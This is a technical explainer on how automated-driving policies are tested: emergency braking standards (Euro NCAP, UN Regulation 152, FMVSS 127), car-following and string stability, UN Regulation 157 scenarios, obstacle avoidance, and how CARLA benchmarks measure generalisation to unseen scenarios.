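The braking target is less demanding than it sounds. At 50 km/h, the gap is 13.9 m and the target travels another 24.1 m before it stops. A car that can brake at 9 m/s² may therefore wait about 2 seconds after the target starts braking. At 5 m/s² it may wait only 1.3 seconds. (Both figures ignore the second or so that the target may take to reach full braking.)

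In the pedestrian tests, the car drives at 10 to 60 km/h towards an adult walking out from the near side at 5 km/h, an adult running from the far side at 8 km/h, or a child coming out from behind parked cars. Each test is run by day and by night. In the cyclist tests, which are run only by day, the cyclist crosses at 10 to 20 km/h. Other sets of tests cover motorcycles, head-on approaches, turns across oncoming traffic, and junctions where parked cars block the view.

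From 60 km/h upwards, the stationary-car test may check the collision warning instead of the automatic braking. In that case, a robot driver brakes at about 4 m/s², starting 1.2 s after the warning. At 80 km/h, the car would need 88 m to stop after the warning, so the warning would have to come about 4 s before impact to prevent contact. An automatic system with a delay of 0.3 s and full braking could wait until 1.5 s before impact. The result therefore depends as much on the driver model the test assumes as on the speed.

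Points depend on the speed at impact. When a car approaches a stationary car at 60 km/h, full avoidance earns all the points for that test, an impact at up to 10 km/h earns 75%, at up to 20 km/h 50%, and at up to 30 km/h 25%. A faster impact is rated "red" and earns nothing. In junction tests, only full avoidance earns points.

The manufacturer predicts the result in every cell of each grid, and the laboratory tests only five cells per grid, chosen at random from those where the manufacturer predicted some success. The three rear-end grids alone have 210 cells. If the predictions were wrong in 10% of cells, all five tests would still match them about 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). Random selection does at least stop the manufacturer from preparing the car specifically for the cells that the laboratory will test.

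The track tests allow only a narrow range of conditions. The surface must be dry, with a peak braking coefficient of at least 0.9, which corresponds to a deceleration of roughly 8.8 m/s². There must be no rain, visibility must exceed 1 km, and in daylight tests the car may not drive towards a low sun or directly away from it. The view ahead must be free of bridges, overhead signs and anything shaped like a vehicle. These rules make results from different laboratories comparable, but they exclude the slippery road on which the policy with the 1.2 s threshold crashes. That policy would therefore get full marks for approaching a stationary car at 50 km/h.

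Two sets of legal requirements use smaller grids. UN Regulation No. 152 governs the approval of emergency braking in cars and vans in Europe, Japan and many other countries. FMVSS 127 is the US standard, which the road-safety regulator NHTSA issued in May 2024. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), it requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must also engage automatically for vehicles at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), though the car does not have to avoid the crash at those speeds.

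| | Euro NCAP | UN Regulation 152 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | 10–80 km/h | Up to 60 km/h | Up to 80 km/h, or 100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Slower car ahead | 30–130 km/h | Up to 60 km/h | Up to 80 km/h, or 100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Braking car ahead | 30–130 km/h, 1 s behind | No test | 50 or 80 km/h, 12–40 m behind |
| Position of car ahead | Centred or offset | Centred | Centred |
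| Pedestrians | Day and night | Day | Day and night |
| To pass | Points fall as impact speed rises | Impact speed below a limit | No contact |
| Needless braking | Manufacturer's dossier, possible track checks | Assessed by the approval authority | Two track tests |

Emergency braking tests differ more in their pass criteria than in their speeds. A passenger car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 60 km/h and hits it at 35 km/h satisfies Regulation 152, scores zero for that test case at Euro NCAP, and would fail the corresponding US test. A claim that a car passed an emergency braking test is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the test.

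The hardest US test with a braking lead car leaves less time to react than the European one. Both vehicles travel at 80 km/h, 12 m apart, and the one in front brakes at 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²). To avoid a collision, a following car that can brake at 9 m/s² must start braking within about 1.5 seconds, compared with about 2.5 seconds in Euro NCAP's version at the same speed. With so little time, the definition of braking onset matters. US federal regulations (eCFR) define it as the moment the lead vehicle's deceleration reaches 0.05 g.

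The US standard is not yet binding on manufacturers. In the Federal Register notice *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian test but rejected most of the changes that manufacturers wanted. Their trade association went to court in January 2025, and the case was still on hold in April 2026, as Harris and colleagues report. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is open for comment, so the 2029 date stands for now.

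### Outside the standard grid

NHTSA delayed the mandate because of test results. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that, in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no failure rates, so it doesn't show how severe these weaknesses are. Both fit the stopping formula, since speed increases the distance needed to stop and poor light lengthens the delay before braking.

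These failures do not come from a lack of equipment. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (IIHS, 2026), from the US insurers' road-safety institute, reports that 20 manufacturers now fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) that they sell in the US. The dispute is about how well the braking has to work. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road-safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the same department is speeding up deployment of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

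Any published grid also gives manufacturers a reason to tune their cars to it. Euro NCAP's Dr van Ratingen told the motoring site CarExpert, "We need to step away from those single point optimisations." The article, *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, describes plans to use AI and real-world data to create a wider range of scenarios.

Euro NCAP has already started on this with "robustness layers", which are small changes to a standard test. The laboratory might turn the target by up to 20 degrees, make a cyclist 5 km/h faster, or let a human driver steer in place of the robot. It might also make the car ahead brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4. At 50 km/h on a dry road, that cuts the time the following car can wait before braking from about 2 seconds to 1.4. The car has to do as well as in the standard test for some changes, but for harder ones, including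 the sharper braking, any result better than red is enough.

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies the changes for pedestrian and cyclist tests in detail, including the diameter of the lamp post. In the standard version, an adult starts 4 m from the middle of the car's path and walks towards it at 5 km/h, which takes 2.9 seconds at constant speed. One variant moves the starting point to 3 m, which shortens the walk to 2.2 seconds. Others put a litter bin, two parked bicycles, four bollards or a second, motionless pedestrian beside the path. In one night test, a stationary car facing the test car shines its headlamps at it.

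These changes have little effect on the braking required. The litter bin tests whether the system still recognises a pedestrian when something else stands nearby, and the shorter walk tests whether it has learned to wait for a longer stretch of movement before it reacts. Running a test with and without one of these changes is especially useful for a policy trained in simulation. If the policy stops for the pedestrian when the bin is absent but hits the pedestrian when it is present, the tester knows that the bin caused the failure.

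The larger changes get weaker checks. Rain, fog, low sun and unusual-looking road users are also robustness layers, but the laboratory doesn't test them on the track. The manufacturer submits data from real driving, and for rain, fog and low sun it only has to show that the function remains available, even though an available system can still brake too late. All the robustness layers together are worth a tenth of the points, so a car that earned none of those points could still score 90%.

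Euro NCAP does not normally run head-on tests, or braking-car tests in which the target travels faster than 100 km/h, because they could damage equipment or injure staff. Manufacturers can support their claims for these test cells with simulation or their own track data. The results therefore rely most on simulation at the highest speeds, where a small error in its model of the tyres or sensors would matter most.

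### Braking for nothing

Emergency-braking tests also need harmless scenarios in which the correct response is to keep going. A policy that brakes whenever it detects an object would pass every test described so far, but it would be hit from behind in traffic.

The stopping formula shows why avoiding collisions conflicts with avoiding unnecessary braking. To be safe at 50 km/h on the slippery road, the policy has to raise its threshold from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds. It then brakes for a parked car 23.6 m ahead, even if it was about to steer round it. With a lower threshold, more of these situations would resolve before it had to brake. A policy that could estimate grip would avoid much of this conflict by braking early only when the road is slippery.

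The US standard includes two such tests, which a 2023 proposal by the US Department of Transportation lists. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate of the kind road crews lay over holes. The plate reflects radar strongly but is not an obstacle. In the other, the car passes between two parked vehicles. The car fails if its system adds more than 0.25 g of braking.

Two tests can catch a crude fault, but they cannot show how often a system brakes unnecessarily in ordinary driving. A system that did so once in 10,000 km would alarm drivers, yet it would almost certainly pass both tests. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h from a speed of 40 km/h or more, Euro NCAP requires the manufacturer to submit a dossier showing that false alarms are rare on real roads, and may check this with harmless scenarios of its own.

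Manufacturers have made needless braking one of their main arguments against the US standard. Harris and colleagues report that the president of the manufacturers' trade association said it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. In its November 2026 proposal, the agency asks for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops. Crash-avoidance tests alone are not enough to judge either side's case. Testers can easily measure false braking in a simulator by replaying thousands of hours of uneventful traffic and counting the hard stops, but the count is reliable only if the simulator realistically models objects that can trigger false braking, such as steel plates in the road.

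These tests are also harder to apply to a policy that drives all the time. On the track, robots hold the car at the test speed until the system intervenes. A driving policy might slow down well before that point, perhaps because it has detected the parked cars that hide the child. That is good driving, but the run is then no longer a test at 50 km/h. The tester can hand over control at a fixed moment, such as 4 seconds before impact, which makes policies comparable but gives them no credit for slowing down earlier. Alternatively, the tester can let the policy drive the whole approach and report its speed along with the result.

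### Following another car

Adaptive speed control keeps the car at a chosen speed on an open road and at a safe distance behind a slower vehicle. It can fail by crashing, by leaving such a large gap that other cars keep cutting in, or by speeding up and braking so often that passengers feel sick.

Speed control on a free road is simple to test. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* covers systems that set their target speed from the detected speed limit, and it averages the car's actual speed over 20 seconds once that speed has settled.

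To test car following, the tester prescribes a speed profile for the car ahead and records how the ego vehicle responds. A useful set of profiles would include a steady speed, a sudden drop from 100 to 70 km/h, a slow wave between 80 and 100 km/h, stop-and-go traffic, and recordings of real drivers. Testers usually measure the smallest gap, the smallest TTC, the hardest braking and the jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). To check generalisation, the tester trains the policy on some profiles and tests it on others. Splitting one driver's recording between training and testing is not enough, because the policy may have learned that driver's habits.

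The standard comparison for a learned controller is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the formula given earlier for simulated traffic. How hard an IDM car brakes depends on the gap $s^*$ that its driver wants to keep, which at speed $v$ is

$$s^* = s_0 + v\,T + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a\,b}}$$

The first term, $s_0$, is the distance the driver keeps in a standing queue, say 2 m. The second adds the distance travelled during a time gap $T$, say 1.5 s. The third grows with the closing speed $\Delta v$. In that term, $b$ is the deceleration the driver finds comfortable.

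With those values and a desired speed $v_0$ of 120 km/h, a maximum acceleration $a$ of 1 m/s², $b$ of 2 m/s² and $\delta$ of 4, a car following steadily at 25 m/s keeps a gap of about 48 m, which is plausible for motorway driving. If the same car is suddenly 40 m behind one doing 15 m/s, a TTC of 4 seconds, its desired gap jumps to 128 m. The formula then gives a deceleration of 9.5 m/s², which is a full emergency stop, although 1.25 m/s² would be enough to match the slower car's speed before reaching it.

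This overreaction matters whenever IDM cars serve as test traffic. If a policy cuts in sharply ahead of an IDM car, that car brakes almost as hard as physics allows and avoids a crash. A human driver who reacted a second later might have hit the policy's car. A policy trained in traffic that always makes room can therefore learn to cut in sharply, and testing it in the same traffic won't reveal the problem.

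### String stability

A controller can follow one car well and still disrupt a line of traffic. If the first car slows by 5 km/h and each following car slows slightly more than the one ahead, cars further back may have to stop. A line of cars is string stable if such disturbances shrink as they pass from car to car.

For a simple controller, the condition can be worked out exactly. Let the car accelerate at

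$$\dot v = k_1\,(s - s_0 - v\,T) + k_2\,(v_{\text{lead}} - v)$$

so that $k_1$ sets how strongly it corrects the gap and $k_2$ how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead. If the lead car's speed varies in a regular wave with frequency $\omega$, the follower's speed varies at the same frequency, and the ratio of the two amplitudes is

$$|G(\omega)| = \sqrt{\frac{k_1^2 + k_2^2\,\omega^2}{(k_1 - \omega^2)^2 + (k_2 + k_1 T)^2\,\omega^2}}$$

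String stability requires this ratio never to exceed 1. Squaring, multiplying out and cancelling leaves a short condition:

$$k_1 T^2 + 2\,k_2\,T \ge 2$$

With $k_1 = 0.2$, $k_2 = 0.6$ and a time gap of 1.5 s, the left side is 2.25 and the line is stable. Shortening the time gap to 1 s lowers the left side to 1.4, and each car then enlarges a slow wave, with a period of about 28 seconds, by about 3%. Nobody would notice this growth in a test with one follower, but the wave almost doubles in size over 20 cars.

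A neural network has no $k_1$ or $k_2$ for the formula, so the tester has to measure the ratio. The lead car speeds up and slows down in waves of different periods, and the tester compares the follower's swings in speed with the leader's. The waves also need to vary in size, because a network may respond mildly to a change of 2 km/h and abruptly to one of 20 km/h. Testing a line of ten or more copies of the policy is also useful, because each copy after the first follows a car driven by the policy, and the policy may never have trained behind such a car. Self-play training does give it that experience.

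### The three cases in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that steer and control their own speed on motorways while the driver need not watch the road. Its three critical scenarios are a braking car ahead, a cut-in, and a cut-out that reveals a stationary car. They combine following another car with emergency braking.

For cut-ins, the regulation requires the system to avoid a collision if the TTC, at the moment the other car enters the lane, exceeds

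$$\frac{\Delta v}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

This is the $\text{TTC}_{\min}$ formula with a delay of 0.35 s, a deceleration of 6 m/s² and the closing speed in place of the car's own speed. For a car closing at 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 s, or 11.8 m. The rule also assumes that the cutting-in car keeps its speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. On a road that allows only 5 m/s², a system with the same delay and closing speed would need 1.35 s, so it could not handle a cut-in at 1.2 s, which it must handle at 6 m/s².

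The regulation uses a "careful and competent" human driver as its reference for deciding which crashes count as preventable. For a cut-in or a cut-out, this driver starts to judge the risk once the other car has moved 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The judgement takes 0.4 s, and another 0.75 s pass before braking starts. The braking then takes 0.6 s to build up to 0.774 g, or 7.59 m/s². Some of this time has already passed when a car cutting in crosses the lane marking, so the single 0.6 s delay used earlier to check whether cut-ins are solvable roughly approximates the time that remains.

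The gradual build-up of braking adds about as much distance as 0.3 s of extra delay, which makes the driver's effective delay 1.45 s. At 60 km/h, this driver needs about 42 m to stop. If the car ahead brakes no harder than the driver does, the gap only needs to be 24 m, the distance the driver's car travels during the delay. The regulation's minimum following time at that speed is 1.6 s, or 26.7 m, so its reference driver can just avoid a collision in this case.

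The cut-out is harder. If the ego vehicle follows at 26.7 m and the car ahead is 4.5 m long, the reference driver avoids the stationary car only if the car ahead starts to swerve at least 11 m before reaching it. If it swerves later, the crash counts as "unpreventable". Cutting the reference driver's reaction time from 0.75 to 0.5 s would reduce this distance by about 4 m, so some of these crashes would count as failures of the system instead. The reference driver also never steers round anything or looks past the car in front. Many real drivers would see the stationary traffic over its roof and have slowed already, so matching the reference driver is a fairly low standard for a cut-out.

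Abdelhamid and colleagues simulated all three cases and compared them with car-following scenes from recorded German motorway traffic. One baseline, which never changed speed or lane, reached its goal in 92% of the 50 recorded scenes but in none of the 600 simulated ones. The seven learned policies scored between 68 and 88% in the recorded scenes, so a test using only ordinary traffic would have ranked them all below a policy that doesn't respond to other cars.

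The artificial cases separate policies better, but their scores should also be compared with a baseline. A policy that chose manoeuvres at random reached its goal in 53% of the braking-car tests, 46% of the cut-ins and 24.5% of the cut-outs. A learned policy that scored 60% would therefore be only 7 percentage points above random on braking cars, but 35.5 points above it on cut-outs.

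## How is obstacle avoidance tested?

A car that brakes in time for a stationary obstacle avoids a crash but is still stuck behind it. An obstacle avoidance test also requires the policy to choose between stopping and steering, find free space beside the obstacle, and return to its lane afterwards. Because the policy can fail at any of these, the tests are harder to design than braking tests and much harder to score.

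### Braking or steering

Leaving out the delay, the stopping formula gives a braking distance of $v^2/(2a)$. To get round the obstacle instead, the car has to move sideways by some distance $y$. At a constant sideways acceleration $a_y$ this takes $\sqrt{2y/a_y}$ seconds, during which the car travels

$$d_{\text{steer}} = v\,\sqrt{\frac{2y}{a_y}}$$

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) gives a more general version of the same relation, solved for the sideways acceleration. If neither vehicle is moving sideways yet, the car needs to accelerate sideways at $2y/\text{TTC}^2$. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets the sideways distance $y$ to half the combined width of the two objects plus a safety margin. For two cars 1.8 m wide and directly in line, a margin of 0.2 m makes $y$ 2 m.

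With $y$ = 2 m, $a_y$ = 6 m/s² and $a$ = 9 m/s², the distances are:

| Speed | Braking | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 3.9 m | 6.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 10.7 m | 11.3 m |
| 100 km/h | 42.9 m | 22.7 m |
| 130 km/h | 72.4 m | 29.5 m |

The braking and steering distances are equal at $v = 2a\sqrt{2y/a_y}$, or about 53 km/h. Above that speed, the car can begin steering later than it would have to begin braking, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and steering distance grows only linearly. A reaction delay adds the same amount to both distances, so it doesn't change the speed at which they are equal.

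If a slippery road limits braking to 5 m/s² and sideways acceleration falls in proportion, to 3.3 m/s², the crossing point drops to 39 km/h. At 50 km/h on that road, with the same 0.3 s delay, steering instead of braking lowers the smallest workable TTC from 1.7 to 1.4 s. The policy that had learned to wait until 1.2 s would still act too late.

This comparison makes steering look better than it is. After the car has shifted 2 m to the side, it is still moving sideways at 4.9 m/s and needs another 2 m to stop that motion. The total of 4 m is more than the width of a typical lane. If the car has to be travelling straight again by the time it reaches the obstacle, the crossing point rises to 75 km/h.

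Real steering also takes time to act. In vehicle tests in *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022), steering moved the car sideways noticeably later than braking individual wheels did, mainly because of lag in the steering system. If steering lags the brakes by 0.2 s, the crossing point in the simple comparison moves from 53 to 66 km/h. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) also limits how fast and how far the wheels can turn, with the limit on how far depending on grip and speed.

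A car can also brake and swerve at the same time. Both draw on the same grip, so a car with 9 m/s² available in total can swerve at 6 m/s² and still brake at about 6.7 m/s². But it can swerve only if it has room, and the formula doesn't account for obstacles such as a truck in the next lane.

Whether a car should brake or steer to avoid a moving obstacle depends on what the obstacle is predicted to do. *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (Chen, 2023) simulates a car travelling at 25 m/s, 26 m behind one doing 16.7 m/s. The system calculates that safe braking needs 42.3 m, roughly the distance for a complete stop, so it steers. If the car ahead kept its speed, the ego vehicle would use up only about 4 m of the gap while braking at 9 m/s² to match it, and the swerve would be unnecessary. In Chen's scenario the car ahead makes an emergency stop,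 so the caution is reasonable. To judge whether a policy chose correctly, a tester first has to establish what information about the other driver was available to it.

### What can vary

An obstacle scenario has at least seven parameters besides the ego vehicle's speed. Five values for each is a fairly coarse grid:

| Parameter | Five possible values |
|---|---|
| Size | 0.3, 0.8, 1.3, 1.8 or 2.5 m wide |
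| Shape | Box, barrier, fallen tree, trailer, parked car |
| Position across the lane | Centre, 0.75 m or 1.5 m to either side |
| Road curvature | Straight, or a radius of 500, 250, 150 or 75 m |
| Occlusion | Visible from 100, 70, 50, 30 or 15 m |
| Adjacent traffic | None, alongside, close behind, oncoming and near, oncoming and far |
| Grip | Dry, wet, slush, packed snow, ice |

Grip alone varies widely with road conditions. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (Lowe and Guvenç, 2021) gives friction coefficients of 0.8 to 1 for dry roads, 0.7 to 0.8 for wet roads, 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow and as little as 0.05 for ice.

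The seven parameters make $5^7$ = 78,125 concrete scenarios, and adding five speeds would raise that to 390,625. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) needed about 220 hours on one graphics processor to run seven policies through 82 test settings, mostly three times each. At that rate, roughly seven minutes a run, testing a single policy in all 78,125 scenarios would take about a year. Covering every pair of values takes only a few dozen runs, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

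The parameters also affect one another. A car travelling at 20 m/s on a bend with a radius of 150 m needs 2.7 m/s² of sideways acceleration to follow the road. If its limit is 6 m/s², it has 3.3 m/s² left for a swerve towards the inside of the bend, and moving 2 m sideways takes 22 m of road instead of the 16 m needed on a straight road. A swerve towards the outside starts more easily, but the car then has only 3.3 m/s² available to steer back.

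*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) varies the difficulty of its tests by how easily the car can see the obstacles. The easy layout has two obstacles on straights shortly after turns, where the car can see them in time. The harder layout has one obstacle on a turn and another just after it. A third layout, on a track with unfamiliar turns, has an obstacle partly hidden on a curve.

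### Obstacles on curves

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Like Driving Policies in Collision Avoidance Tasks* (Emuna, Borowsky and Biess, 2020), one of the earlier studies of learned avoidance, found this combination to be the weak point. The study trained a policy on a simulated 4.7 km circuit with two lanes and 17 barricades. The policy received the car's speed and position, the distances to the nearest obstacles, and 288 range measurements in all directions. The reward favoured driving like a particular human, whose path and speed the researchers had recorded over eight laps. One version copied the human's average path and speed. Another copied a different sample of the human's varied driving in each training run, and it generalised better, avoiding every obstacle on the first new road it was tested on.

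The researchers then tested the second version on a 3.14 km road with three obstacle layouts: alternating sides every 50 m, random sides about every 100 m, and random groups of two to four. It drove in a fairly human way but failed to avoid obstacles on sharp curves. The training circuit had both curves and obstacles, but no obstacles on sharp curves. Emuna and colleagues don't report how many obstacles the policy hit, so the failure rate is unknown. The policy also tended to drive faster than the human it copied, so some of those crashes may have happened because it entered the bend with too little grip left to steer around the obstacle.

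*ADAPS* (Li, Wolinski and Lin, 2019) tested obstacle avoidance separately from lane following. The policy learned lane following from camera images. It learned obstacle avoidance from a single simulated accident on a straight road, which a program expanded into thousands of training images with safe ways to avoid it. In tests with the obstacle at 50 positions across a 3 m line, the policy succeeded in all 50 runs on the straight road but in none on a curved road, although it could drive the curve perfectly when it was empty. It had therefore coped with new obstacle positions but not with a new road shape. After training on one accident on the curve, it succeeded in all 50 runs there too. This doesn't show that it had learned to handle curves in general, because the added accident and the test were on the same kind of curved road.

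### Scoring more than collisions

In *ADAPS*, a run counted as a success only if the car stayed in its lane and resumed normal driving after the obstacle. Success rates can be lower when the definition requires more than avoiding a collision. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a steering policy for a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3. A stationary obstacle stood 40 m along the road, and the car had to pass it and return to its lane by 80 m. None of the three versions hit the obstacle, but one reached the target without leaving the road or turning too far sideways in 70% of its runs, another in 90% and the third in 100%.

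With ten random seeds per version, the difference between 70 and 100% could be chance. The experiment also doesn't test generalisation, because the obstacle was in the same place in training and testing. It does show that a collision count can miss large differences between versions, since none of the three had any collisions.

Needless swerving is another failure that causes no collision. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) tested its policy of the same name by moving roadworks from the ego lane to the lane beside it, and then to the side of the road. The policy planned the same swerve each time. It had learned a fixed reaction to roadworks rather than how to find free space, which the study attributes to the small variety of obstacles in CARLA. In a test with obstacles only in the ego lane, that reaction would have looked like successful avoidance.

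A policy can also avoid every collision by stopping and never starting again. In *MILER* (2026), two vehicles using a policy trained in simulation drove three laps of a 3 km test track with trees, poles and hairpin bends. One stopped on its last lap because it predicted obstacles too cautiously.

A useful test set needs obstacles that the car can pass, obstacles beside its path that it should ignore, and fully blocked roads where it should stop. In each case the tester has to record whether the policy tried to pass and whether the car touched anything.

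### Narrow gaps and a vending machine

Bulat and colleagues did this for seven policies in CARLA. In one set of scenarios, two parked cars leave a gap that narrows in 12 steps from 3.64 m to nothing. The ego vehicle is 1.84 m wide, and the researchers count a gap as passable if it is at least 2.30 m wide, to allow for mirrors and a margin. At the four settings narrower than that, the correct response is to stop. In another set, a vending machine sticks out 0.49 to 0.68 m into the lane and always leaves at least 2.32 m free. Each policy drove every setting three times. The table leaves out PlanT 2.0, which the researchers tested in three separately trained versions.

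| Policy | Gap between parked cars needed for a clean pass | Stops at blocked gaps, out of 12 | Driving score at blocked gaps | Clean passes of vending machine, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 2.51 m | 11 | 39.2 | 20 |
| TF++ | 2.79 m | 12 | 40.6 | 8 |
| TFv6 | 2.84 m | 12 | 39.1 | 0 |
| BridgeDrive | 2.90 m | 0 | 36.1 | 0 |
| SimLingo | 3.38 m | 0 | 52.2 | 0 |
| Rule-based expert | 3.14 m | 12 | 37.8 | 0 |

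SimLingo has the highest driving score at the blocked gaps because it pushes through them, and the progress it made raised its score more than the penalty for contact lowered it. BridgeDrive also drove through every time, pushing one parked car as far as 55 m, but scored lowest. Since the same behaviour received both the highest and lowest scores, the driving score doesn't show how well a policy handles blocked roads.

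The shape of the obstacle seems to matter as well as the width of the gap. When street barriers and a vending machine formed the gap instead of parked cars, SimLingo needed only 2.44 m, the least of any policy, and HiP-AD needed 2.85 m, the most. At 2.7 m, HiP-AD usually gets between parked cars but scrapes the barriers, while SimLingo does the opposite. The layouts also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape. A stricter test placed 14 different objects 0.5 m into a lane with about 8 m free. TFv6 passed 12 of them in every run but stopped for the vending machine in two of three runs and for a plastic chair in two of three. With so few runs, this is only a hint that the kind of object, rather than the space it took up, changed the decision.

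The rule-based expert, whose driving supplied the training examples for TFv6 and BridgeDrive, hit the vending machine in all 36 runs, and so did both of those policies. A tester who used the expert to check whether the scenarios were solvable would have rejected them all, even though HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20 runs. TF++ touched the machine only three times, mostly because it stopped in 25 runs where it had room to pass.

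A clean pass can still be too close to a barrier. TFv6, TF++ and BridgeDrive made 42 clean passes between the barriers. In 15 of them, the car cleared a barrier by less than 0.13 m, the allowance for a wing mirror, yet the driving scores were still 86 to 97.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one policy is better than another, because CARLA runs are not exactly repeatable after a collision. Five runs of one scenario with the same random seed produced two outcomes, scoring 53.7 and 32.2. The 5 cm difference between TF++ and TFv6 is well within this run-to-run variation.

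A policy may also do poorly on an unfamiliar road with obstacles for reasons unrelated to the obstacles. In *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a small robot car on one map with randomly placed obstacles and tested them on two others, with two obstacle layouts on each. Their standard policy drove only 37% as far on the harder new map as on the easier one, both with and without obstacles. Only the runs without obstacles reveal that the policy was failing to follow the lane.

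Bulat and colleagues have no matching set of familiar obstacles, so their results show where each policy fails but not how much of the failure comes from unfamiliarity. Gerstenecker and colleagues pair familiar routes with altered ones, so their results can separate failures caused by unfamiliarity from other failures.

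## How is generalisation measured, and how much do policies lose on unseen scenarios?

A generalisation gap is meaningful only if the familiar and unfamiliar scenarios are about equally hard, which is difficult to arrange. The four main test designs each keep something different out of training: particular parameter values, whole scenario types, whole maps, or one specific change to an otherwise familiar scene.

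### Four ways to keep tests separate from training

The mildest design holds out parameter values. If training covers a car ahead that brakes at 2 to 6 m/s² from a gap of 20 to 60 m, the tester can set aside a random fifth of these concrete scenarios. That mostly checks whether the policy has memorised individual runs, because on a fine grid nearly every held-out scenario has a close neighbour in training. In the Michigan cut-in library, neighbours differ by only 2 m of gap or 0.4 m/s of closing speed. Holding out a whole block is more informative, for example every run with a gap under 30 m and braking above 5 m/s². The policy has to handle a short gap and hard braking together after meeting them only separately in training. But these are also the hardest runs in the range, so even a policy trained on them would do worse on them than on the rest.

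Holding out a scenario type, such as cut-ins, means removing every example of it from training and then testing the policy on it. This shows whether the policy has learned something that applies beyond the events in its training, such as keeping enough distance to stop. Some scenario types are harder than others, so the fair comparison is with a policy that trained on cut-ins, run on the same tests.

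Testing on a held-out map changes the roads but keeps the types of event. CARLA makes this easy to set up because it comes with a dozen separate towns, but it is easy to forget to keep the held-out towns out of the choice of checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training). Checkpoint scores vary partly by chance, so a tester who keeps whichever checkpoint drives best in the held-out town has fitted the policy to that town. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) kept Town03 and Town04 out of training, fine-tuning and checkpoint selection. The study also trained five copies of its policy from different random starting points, which helps to separate a real effect from luck in training.

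A new town changes lane widths, bends, junctions and buildings at once, so a failure there doesn't show which change caused it. Testing other changes, such as the new traffic densities in *DriveVLM-RL*, also helps.

A paired design deals with this problem. It pairs each changed scenario with an unchanged one in the same place, and the two differ in only one way, such as whether the brake lights on the car ahead work. A consistent difference in the results must then come from that change. However, the tester has to think of the change beforehand.

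### When the test repeats the training

Many benchmark results in CARLA come from tests that use none of these designs. *Bench2Drive* (2024) supplies 2 million frames of training data covering 44 types of scenario, including cut-ins, overtaking and detours. It tests policies on 220 routes of about 150 m, five for each of the same types, in towns that also appear in the training data. A policy can score well by recognising a situation and repeating what the expert did in the training data.

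*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a policy gains from training in the test town. Its policy, TFv6, was trained with and without data from Town13, and both versions were then run on 20 routes there, each about 12 km long with roughly 100 scenarios. The version trained with Town13 data scored 14.65 out of 100 and the version trained without it scored 4.04, a fall of 72%. An older policy, TransFuser++ (TF++), fell from 4.94 to 2.12. Without Town13 data, TFv6 completed only 40% of the average route instead of 72%, but it didn't commit noticeably more infractions for the distance it drove.

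A very similar experiment found no loss. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, removed Town11 and Town13 from the training data of a camera-based policy, DrivoR, and tested it on the *Bench2Drive* routes in those towns. Its driving score was 61.0 with the towns in training and 61.2 without them. Removing them also raised its success rate from 24.1% to 27.7%, or about two more routes out of 55.

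I suspect nothing more mysterious than route length and a weaker policy.

DrivoR fails about three-quarters of these routes even in towns it was trained on, so its score has little room to fall. Each route also contains only one scenario, whereas a long route can turn a small loss per scenario into a large loss in the score. Suppose a policy gets through 99% of scenarios in a familiar town and 98% in an unfamiliar one. A test with 55 scenarios will rarely detect the difference, but the chance of getting through 100 scenarios in a row falls from 37% to 13%.

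Löwens and colleagues also found that a policy can pass some tests without observing the traffic. They replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored features from earlier drives at the same spot, which describe the road but not the vehicles currently on it. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses real recordings and scores a single four-second plan, the policy's score fell only from 93.7 to 91.1. On Bench2Drive, where it had to keep driving, its score fell from 61.0 to 34.7.

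Even there, it completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction, including all five in which a car cuts in from a motorway slip road. It had no way of detecting the other car, but it had learned to slow down before the merge every time. Anyone who saw only those five results would wrongly conclude that the policy handles cut-ins well.

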